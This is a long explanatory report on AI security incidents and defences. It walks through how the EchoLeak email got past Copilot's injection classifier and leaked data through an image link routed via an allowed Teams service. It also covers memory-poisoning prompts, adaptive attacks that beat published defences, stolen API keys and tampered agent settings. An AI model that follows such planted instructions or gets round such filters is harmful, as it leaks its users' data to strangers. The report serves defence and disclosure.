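The US government has argued in court that a developer's influence over its own model can be a security risk. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from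 using them in Pentagon work.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a California court ruled for the company. The court found that the law at issue in that case applies to sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not to a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly.

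On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version after delivery, but according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them.

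Anthropic replied that the law requires malice, which Hegseth had not found, and that he had other reasonable options. It also argued that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. The court rejected all of these arguments, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The majority was right that training gives a developer lasting influence over a model, even over copies it can no longer access. But this is true of every developer, so it can't be used to tell a dangerous supplier from a safe one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out, the ruling could therefore apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. Anthropic had also stated its restrictions openly, which gave the Pentagon a warning that Grok's users did not have in May 2025, and the Pentagon could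 have bought another model.

### Published prompts, change logs and outside tests

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders see some changes. Anyone could read the "politically incorrect" line in July, and Czopek could link it to what Grok posted. But publishing the prompt did not prevent the posts, and the public file was probably not a complete record of what Grok received, because xAI said the old instructions came in through other code. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few large developers that published their prompts, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

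A useful change log would record the full text that the software sends to the model and every change to the filters and the model version. It would have to record these automatically, because the person who changed Grok's prompt in May evaded a manual review. Even a complete log would not explain what a model learned in training. A model can look up its owner's opinions without any published instruction to do so.

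Outside testing can find such behaviour if the tests examine topics separately. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) checked several models every two weeks from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1, and its censorship showed only when the researchers looked at Chinese political topics separately. Testers also need a baseline to compare answers with. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* used mostly Western models and acknowledges that Chinese ones could have given different results.

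A test applies only to the version tested. Amazon's copy of R1 behaved differently from DeepSeek's. A company can also change a hosted model the day after a test or, as Moonshot did, pass requests to a different model without saying so. Customers who download a model can at least keep the version they tested.

Official testing also covers this subject less consistently than it did. CAISI measured political bias in 2025, but it reported no censorship scores in its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, or in its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute.

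## EchoLeak: an email that made an assistant leak data

Outsiders who cannot change a model's training or system prompt can still influence what it does for one user by sending that user text the model will read. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, wrote an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send an employee's confidential data to a stranger's server. The employee did not have to click anything or even open the email. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws).

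### How the data got out

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a scenario in which the attacker had no access to the organisation's files or to its Copilot, which only employees could use. The attacker could only send an employee an email, but Copilot could read everything that the employee could.

The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the researchers phrased the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Office emails often ask the reader to gather information, and the classifier let this one through.

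Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and files, and the researchers needed it to pick their email even if the question was about something else. Such search tools often convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. A short email on one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered many everyday office topics. Copilot's permission checks did not exclude the email, because employees may read their own mail.

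The model now had the question, the internal documents and the email in a single sequence of tokens, and it followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information available. That information could come from earlier messages in the chat or from any file Copilot had retrieved. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation controlled what the model did with data from inside it.

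Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the researchers had the model add the stolen data to the end of a web address. When a browser requests that address, the server can record the full address, including the data. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had the model present the address as an image, which browsers load automatically.

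The last safeguard was a rule on Copilot's web page that let the browser load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's. But a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch any address it received, so the browser contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server. The email also told the model not to mention it as a source, and the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

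The flaws in the link filter and the Teams service were ordinary web security mistakes, and fixing either one would have stopped this version of the attack. It would have been much harder to stop the model from following instructions in the email.

### The fix and the question of harm

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May with a change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published the details on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips images and less common links from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. These measures block the routes the attack used but do not make the model better at telling an email's instructions from the employee's.

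Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes. There was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft holds most of the relevant records.

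EchoLeak was new because it could steal data without the user clicking anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier demonstration that used a Copilot flaw from February 2024. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide the results as invisible characters in a link, which the user had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in real use.

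A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when users connected it to Gmail. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that made the agent find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address, and visit that address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

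### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as another example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that can access private data, read text from strangers and send data out. He had already seen this kind of attack in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft, but each is useful, since an assistant has to read incoming mail to answer it, for example.

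The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent with enough permissions can also do damage without sending data anywhere. For example, a planted instruction might make it delete files or pay a false invoice.

Browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, are especially exposed because every page they visit contains text from someone else, and they can send data out by opening a web address or filling in a form. They may also be logged in to the user's bank or email. When Anthropic tested its Claude for Chrome extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of the tests before the company added safeguards, according to Willison.

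Attackers also plant instructions in the tools people install for their agents. Between July and October 2026, the company Ox Security examined more than 540,000 open-source components, including agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 26% of the skills Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or similar manipulation, and 44% contained instructions for agents to send data out. These percentages cover only the suspicious skills, so they do not show how likely a randomly chosen skill is to be dangerous.

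### Instructions that stay in memory

An injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, unless the assistant reads the attacker's text again. But if the assistant saves the injected instruction in its long-term memory, the instruction can affect conversations weeks later, when the user has no reason to connect a strange answer with the page that caused it.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using this method for advertising. They put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and each button opened an assistant with a prompt already written into the link. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and free tools made the technique easy to copy.

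Those figures count attempts, not how often an assistant saved the instruction or how much its recommendations changed. But the method has an advantage over EchoLeak for the attacker. The text arrives in the user's own message, so a model that ignores instructions in emails and web pages may still follow it. Asking users to approve each new memory would help if they could see its exact wording and source.

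### Why models follow planted text

The role-tag experiments by Ye and colleagues suggested that models judge a passage's source largely by its style. Attackers take advantage of this. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used automated programs to find injections that worked, many of which imitated system instructions. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan, has warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

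Other injections look like part of the user's task and need not contain any suspicious words. The attacker may present the harmful action as a step that company policy requires before the agent can finish, or claim that the original task is already complete.

A model also can't ignore every instruction in an email, because people often want an assistant to act on their mail. "Please send the contract to our lawyer" could be a legitimate request from a colleague or an attempt to steal the contract. Which one it is depends on who wrote it, what the user wants and who the lawyer is, and the email may not contain that information.

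David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. In EchoLeak, Copilot had the employee's access to company files and used it for a stranger.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that this is misleading because a real attacker can study the defence and change tactics. They tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. Their automated attackers proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences.

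For most of the 12 defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Against the adaptive attackers, most of the rates rose above 90%. The table shows results for the main defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
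| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The defences faced different tests, so small differences between these figures mean little. The conditions also favoured the attackers. When attacking the filters, for example, they could see how suspicious the filter had found each attempt, which someone emailing a company normally can't. But the people in the competition had only limited feedback, and as a group they still succeeded in every scenario in a subset. The automated search succeeded in 69% of those same scenarios.

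### Training and filters

MetaSecAlign illustrates the problem with training on known attacks. Only 2% of the attacks on a standard list worked against it, but 96% of adaptive attacks did. Collecting more attacks does not necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small model. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried new attacks on 40 tasks known to be weak spots. In the worst case, the model trained on the larger collection failed 19 tasks, while the other failed 11.

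The test had only 40 tasks, but the same thing happened in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They think the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked, so the larger collection contained little new. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%.

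Filters can do much more damage to ordinary work. When PromptGuard detects an attack in a document, it removes the whole document, including anything the agent needed from it. In one test it blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work could plant text that triggers the filter.

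Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, since they are easy to add and stop simple attacks. Developers use related classifiers to stop users from misusing a model, but those are designed to detect harmful requests. They could miss an injected instruction to forward a spreadsheet, which may not be harmful in itself.

### User confirmation

An agent can also ask its user before doing something risky. This works best for rare actions that are easy to understand, such as paying a stated sum to a named account. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because software does not normally ask permission to display an answer that contains an image.

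Asking users for permission also does little good if they can't see what they are approving. In the 2024 Copilot attack, the user had to click a link, but the stolen data in it was invisible. If an agent asks about every small step, people are likely to start approving requests without reading them. Anthropic's Claude Code now uses a classifier by default to block potentially dangerous tool calls.

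### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

Some developers instead assume that planted text will deceive the model, and they use ordinary software to limit the consequences. One example is CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that uses two models. The first model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. For the office assistant, the program might find the printing firm's latest email, extract the amount due and draft a reply. The second model reads the email to extract the amount, but it cannot call tools.

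Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It checks every tool call beforehand against a set of rules, which might forbid sending figures from an internal spreadsheet to an outside address. If the email contains a hidden request for that spreadsheet, the request does not affect the plan, because the first model never sees the email.

Microsoft's FIDES also controls where information can go, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such a control could have stopped EchoLeak by keeping internal data out of any URL that points outside the company, if it covered images in Copilot's answers as well as tool calls.

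Nasr and colleagues did not test this kind of design, so their results are little evidence of how well it works. A dishonest email can still give the wrong amount for an invoice, and someone has to write rules that are strict enough to be safe without blocking normal work. The design is also better suited to tasks that the model can plan in advance. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the model can't write a useful plan until it has read the email, so the plan again depends on a stranger's instructions.

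### Test results from late 2026

Newer models resist known injections much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people wrote for public competitions. A single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

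These scores depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. In July, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. The figure in the September system card was 4.8%, probably because the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

On Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates of successful attack within 15 attempts, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, has the highest rate, at 94.3%. A company that runs an open-weight model itself also has to supply its own filters.

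OpenAI separates attacks typed into the chat from those hidden in content that an agent reads. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the typed attacks and 3.77% of the hidden ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports failure rates equivalent to 0.01% and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. The failure rate fell proportionally much less for hidden attacks, the kind used in EchoLeak. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so the 2.87% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.1%.

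Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios against Shade, an attack program that Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios using earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added probes that check tool call results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. This reduced Shade's success to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. The same model can therefore look almost immune or quite vulnerable depending on the test.

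For browser agents, safeguards outside the model make a large difference. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, the success rate was zero across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic's September browser tests reused attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7, so the tests may underestimate how well attacks developed directly against the newest model would work.

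### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can still be dangerous, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one success is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, *P* is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers *P* to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to about 63%.

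Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time in a 2025 test. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are easy to break, so many of the later attempts are spent on those where almost every attack fails.

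The Shade results show the same effect. The figures below are for models with Anthropic's probes switched on and with extended reasoning.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 45% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 28% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 13% | 16% |

The formula therefore tends to overestimate the danger to any one target. But it shows why a success rate per attempt is not enough to judge a product. Opus 5 stopped more than 99% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded in over a quarter of the scenarios.

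An attacker can also send one email to thousands of companies. Many of them use the same assistant with the same filters, so an email that works on one may work on most of the others. A 1% success rate therefore does not mean that the email will work on 1% of companies. The shared assistant made EchoLeak dangerous, but it also meant that Microsoft could fix the flaw for every customer at once.

Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests are harsher than most real attacks, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent and may be detected after repeated failures. These limits apply to a company's private agent, but less to a widely sold product, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account. Aim Labs' email worked even though the lab did not know which search method Copilot used.

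### Whether a complete fix is possible

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed, because a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He warns customers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" it, and advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction.

The companies that sell agents largely agree. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that a full solution may never come, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS describes even the 1% attack success rate in one of Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk. The companies respond by using several defences at once. In Claude Code, for example, the probes check what comes in and a classifier checks what the agent tries to do, so an attack must get past both. This helps most when the two fail for different reasons. Nasr and colleagues found that adding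 more filters of the same kind did not solve the problem.

Supporters of designs like CaMeL have a stronger reply. These designs can guarantee that untrusted text never triggers certain actions, even if the text fully deceives the model. David C himself favours safeguards of this kind, which do not depend on a model's judgement. But they guarantee only what their rules cover, and the model remains as easy to deceive as before.

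For companies using agents today, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends established measures such as isolating agents from other systems, giving them as few permissions as possible and keeping logs. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries to make an injection work, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. If an organisation can't accept the risk that remains, he suggests the task may not be a good use for a language model.

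Companies built SQL databases into their websites long before most of them had dealt with SQL injection, and about a decade of data breaches followed. They are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they do not design for prompt injection from the start.

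## The Binance theft and the trade in stolen AI access

An AI assistant with access to a company's systems is also useful to an intruder who has already broken in. In October 2026, hackers who had taken over one engineer's computer at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, used the company's internal AI tool to take over two more. Nine days later they stole about $6.3 billion in what was probably the largest cryptocurrency theft in history.

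Other criminals want access to the AI itself, so they steal API keys from companies that pay for language models, then use or sell the keys.

### From a tampered download to the wallets

Binance published its first report on the theft on 3 November. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet infrastructure team searched for a popular AI coding tool and ended up installing a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and the names of his colleagues.

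In September someone posing as a project director contacted a different Binance engineer through a genuine job-hunting platform. The engineer had one interview with a supposed HR representative and another with the supposed chief executive of a company that did not exist. The interviewers then asked him to download code onto his work computer as a test. The code contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.

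On 20 October the attackers used this computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June, and on it they found a token, a kind of digital pass, that let its holder deploy new programs on Binance's servers.

On 29 October they used his stolen credentials to log in to the other engineer's computer, and from there deployed a program that reached the service for signing transfers out of Binance's wallets. Binance's own systems signed the transfers, so the attackers did not have to steal the wallets' private keys. Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, according to the analysis firm TRM Labs, quoted in The News International's *Binance confirms advanced EIP-7702 exploits and compromised DevOps laptop*.

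Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and Binance covered customers' losses. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), Binance had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used similar tricks.

### The attribution to North Korea

On 31 October, the FBI blamed the theft on North Korea, specifically on TraderTraitor, its name for North Korean hackers who target cryptocurrency. TRM Labs and another analysis firm, Chainalysis, had reached the same conclusion within a day of the theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI also listed 628 cryptocurrency addresses so that other companies could block the stolen money.

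The FBI did not name any individuals or establish how the attackers got in, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). North Korea rejected the accusation, and President Trump told reporters that "we don't know if it's North Korea", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026). He gave no evidence for a different culprit.

The fake interview fits the group's earlier methods. Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto's DMM* (2024) describes a TraderTraitor hacker who posed as a recruiter and sent an employee of a wallet software company a malicious "pre-employment test". But anyone could have copied that method after the FBI published it, so the movement of the money is probably better evidence of who was responsible than the similarity between the two attacks.

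### What is known about the AI tool

Binance established that on 20 October the attackers used the first engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the other two computers. According to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, Binance did not say what the tool was or how it gave them that control.

The attackers may have used prompt injection or exploited an ordinary software bug. Or they may have given the tool instructions from the engineer's account, and the tool may have had enough access to his colleagues' computers to carry them out. In that case, the fix would be to reduce permissions, since there would be no bug. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the hackers took advantage of a "flaw" in the tool, but the passages it quotes from Binance do not mention one.

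There is also no public evidence that the attackers used a language model of their own. The day after the theft, two analysts said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that they had seen no sign of AI in the attack. Binance's later report showed that the victim's AI did play a part.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the firm Cybore, considers this the new part of the case. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, he thinks the other steps needed no language model: the infected package manager, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permissions.

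Earlier thefts support Segal's argument. Google suspects, with moderate confidence, that TraderTraitor robbed another cryptocurrency organisation in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026). The hackers tricked a developer into downloading a file, moved from the developer's work computer into the company's cloud systems, and found a token with far-reaching permissions. They did this without hijacking a company AI tool, so the Binance attackers might have managed without one too. But Segal's argument is about what the attack required, and the attackers could still have used AI to write the malware or the recruiter's messages without leaving any sign of it.

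### GTG-50020: production keys in a test environment

GTG-50020 is Anthropic's name for the Russian-speaking criminal group that used prompt injection to steal API keys from an AI vendor's testing environment. Before it turned to AI companies, the group broke into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In one case it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it.

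The vendor ran its automated evaluations in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate test code. But the sandbox also held the vendor's production keys, which its live products used. Once the group had these keys, its software automatically used them instead of the group's own.

The group then used the same infrastructure to attack roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, repeating one method with small changes for each target. Anthropic does not say how many of these companies lost keys. The group tried more than a dozen routes to its stated goal, access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

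### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE: altered Claude Code settings

The second attack did not involve deceiving a model. Google attributes it to MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, a "suspected" North Korean group that attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). Google tracks this group separately from TraderTraitor, although both have used fake recruiters.

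According to *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026), the hackers used recruiter profiles with AI-generated photographs to lead victims to fake meeting pages, which told them to run a supposed diagnostic script to fix a problem with the call. This gave the hackers access to the company's network, and from there they moved on to its internal code repositories.

They changed a settings file for Claude Code there. Teams share such files so that everyone's assistant works the same way, and the files can include commands that run automatically. After the change, Claude Code downloaded malware called SOMBERMEME whenever a developer started it in that project. Google calls SOMBERMEME a backdoor, in the older sense of a program that gives an intruder access to a computer.

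The hackers needed only permission to edit the repository, not a flaw in Claude Code, because running commands from the settings file is a documented feature. Training Claude to resist prompt injection would not have helped, since the software ran the command without any input from the model.

### Tampered packages, from Nx to LiteLLM

Programmers build most software from packages that other people maintain, so an attacker who alters one popular package can reach everyone who installs the new version. In August 2025, attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. The added code searched developers' computers for credentials. As in the Binance theft, the attackers also used the victims' own AI, instructing coding assistants already installed on those computers to help with the search.

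In late March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising several popular software projects. They included LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to models from different providers, and Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP added a program to them that stole cloud credentials from the systems where victims built their software. TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups.

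LiteLLM is an attractive target because it is a gateway and needs keys for every provider it connects to. Attackers compromised it again in October 2026, when one of its official releases contained a program that stole credentials, according to Cornelißen.

Tampered packages spread much further than the other two attacks. GTG-50020 had to attack each company separately, and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's altered file affected only people who worked on that project. But a popular package also has many users who may notice a problem, while a line in one company's private repository may go unread for months.

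### Why thieves want API keys

The service that runs a model generally checks the key and not the person using it, so a thief doesn't need the owner's password or phone. Anthropic sums up the value of a stolen key as loot, compute and cover, meaning that a thief can resell it, get free computing and hide their identity.

Many keys are easy to find because developers leave them in public code, websites and mobile apps. A criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for such secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a server used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. SecurityBrief US reports that some malware now also looks for coding assistants' settings files, which may contain keys in plain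 text.

Free computing matters more to criminals now that they use agents, which can send thousands of requests in a single attack. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's stolen key to run their attacks for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an identity platform.

A stolen key also hides the identity of the person using it. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude for a month to attack European political parties, media and think tanks, entirely on stolen keys. The activist rotated between the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the real owners, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some of which included people's political opinions. Tracing such requests leads first to an innocent customer, and blocking the key interrupts that customer's work too.

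But a thief cannot get the most out of all three at once. Selling a key to many users or running large attacks with it produces a bill that the owner is likely to notice, and then the key stops working.

### Charges and resale prices

Google calls this kind of theft LLMJacking. In some cases in 2026, charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and in some they reached $1 million before the attackers lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

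Often one group steals the access and another runs a service that pools it and sells subscriptions. Jet Night, one such service, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 requests with stolen keys in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

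The bill is based on the provider's normal prices, but the thieves sell the same access for a fraction of them, so it is a poor measure of what they earn. Google's figures are probably higher than the typical loss, because they come from incidents serious enough for a company to call in investigators.

Google found that average underground prices for AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief US. This suggests demand has grown faster than supply, though the accounts on sale may also have become more valuable.

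Google believes Jet Night can make a profit at $60 only by using stolen keys. But a dishonest seller can also profit by substituting a cheaper model. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' own Claude credentials, which it sold to other resellers.

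A much smaller theft can hurt a small company more. In February 2026, a Mexican firm with three developers, which normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, was charged $82,314 for 48 hours. A Google representative initially indicated that the firm would have to pay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*.

### Which defences would have helped

Each of the usual defences would have helped in some of these cases but very little in others. The ratings below are rough, especially for Binance, because little is known about its AI tool.

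| Defence | Binance | GTG-50020 | MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE | Tampered packages | Key resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | Little | Some | Little | Some | Much |
| Spending limits | None | Some | None | Little | Much |
| Narrow permissions | Much | Much | Some | Much | Some |
| Isolated test environments | Much | Much, if they hold no real keys | Some | Some | Little |
| Logs of agent actions | Some | Some | Little | Little | Some |

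**Short-lived keys** expire after a few minutes or hours, so a thief has little time to sell them. They would have reduced the value of what GTG-50020 and TeamPCP took. A lifetime of eight hours would still be too long, since Jet Night's supplier ran up nearly $1 million in less time than that. Short-lived keys also do little against an intruder who is still on the victim's computer. The Binance attackers controlled the engineers' machines for nine days, and if the deployment token had expired, they could probably have waited for the next one.

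**Spending limits** have to stop requests automatically, because an alert only notifies the owner, perhaps in the middle of the night. However, under a strict limit, a thief who uses up the allowance also shuts down the company's product. The limit must also be one that an intruder cannot change or bypass. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 tried to create extra keys and switch on more services in its victims' accounts, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. In several cases, the victims had not been using the AI services until the attackers turned them on. Limits on AI spending would not have affected the Binance theft, which did not involve charges for using a model.

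**Narrow permissions** would have helped in more cases than any other measure. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction. If the token on the engineer's laptop had not allowed him to deploy programs near the signing service, or if deployment had required a second person's approval, the attackers would have needed another route. The evaluation sandbox could have used a separate key with access to one model and a small budget. Cornelißen recommends that teams defend against MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE by treating changes to an assistant's settings like changes to code and having a designated person review them.

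An access key can also gain permissions without anyone noticing. Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on public websites that could give access to Gemini, according to The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026). Developers had published many of them for harmless purposes such as displaying maps, and the keys gained access to Gemini when someone switched it on in the same project. Google has since begun blocking leaked keys from accessing Gemini.

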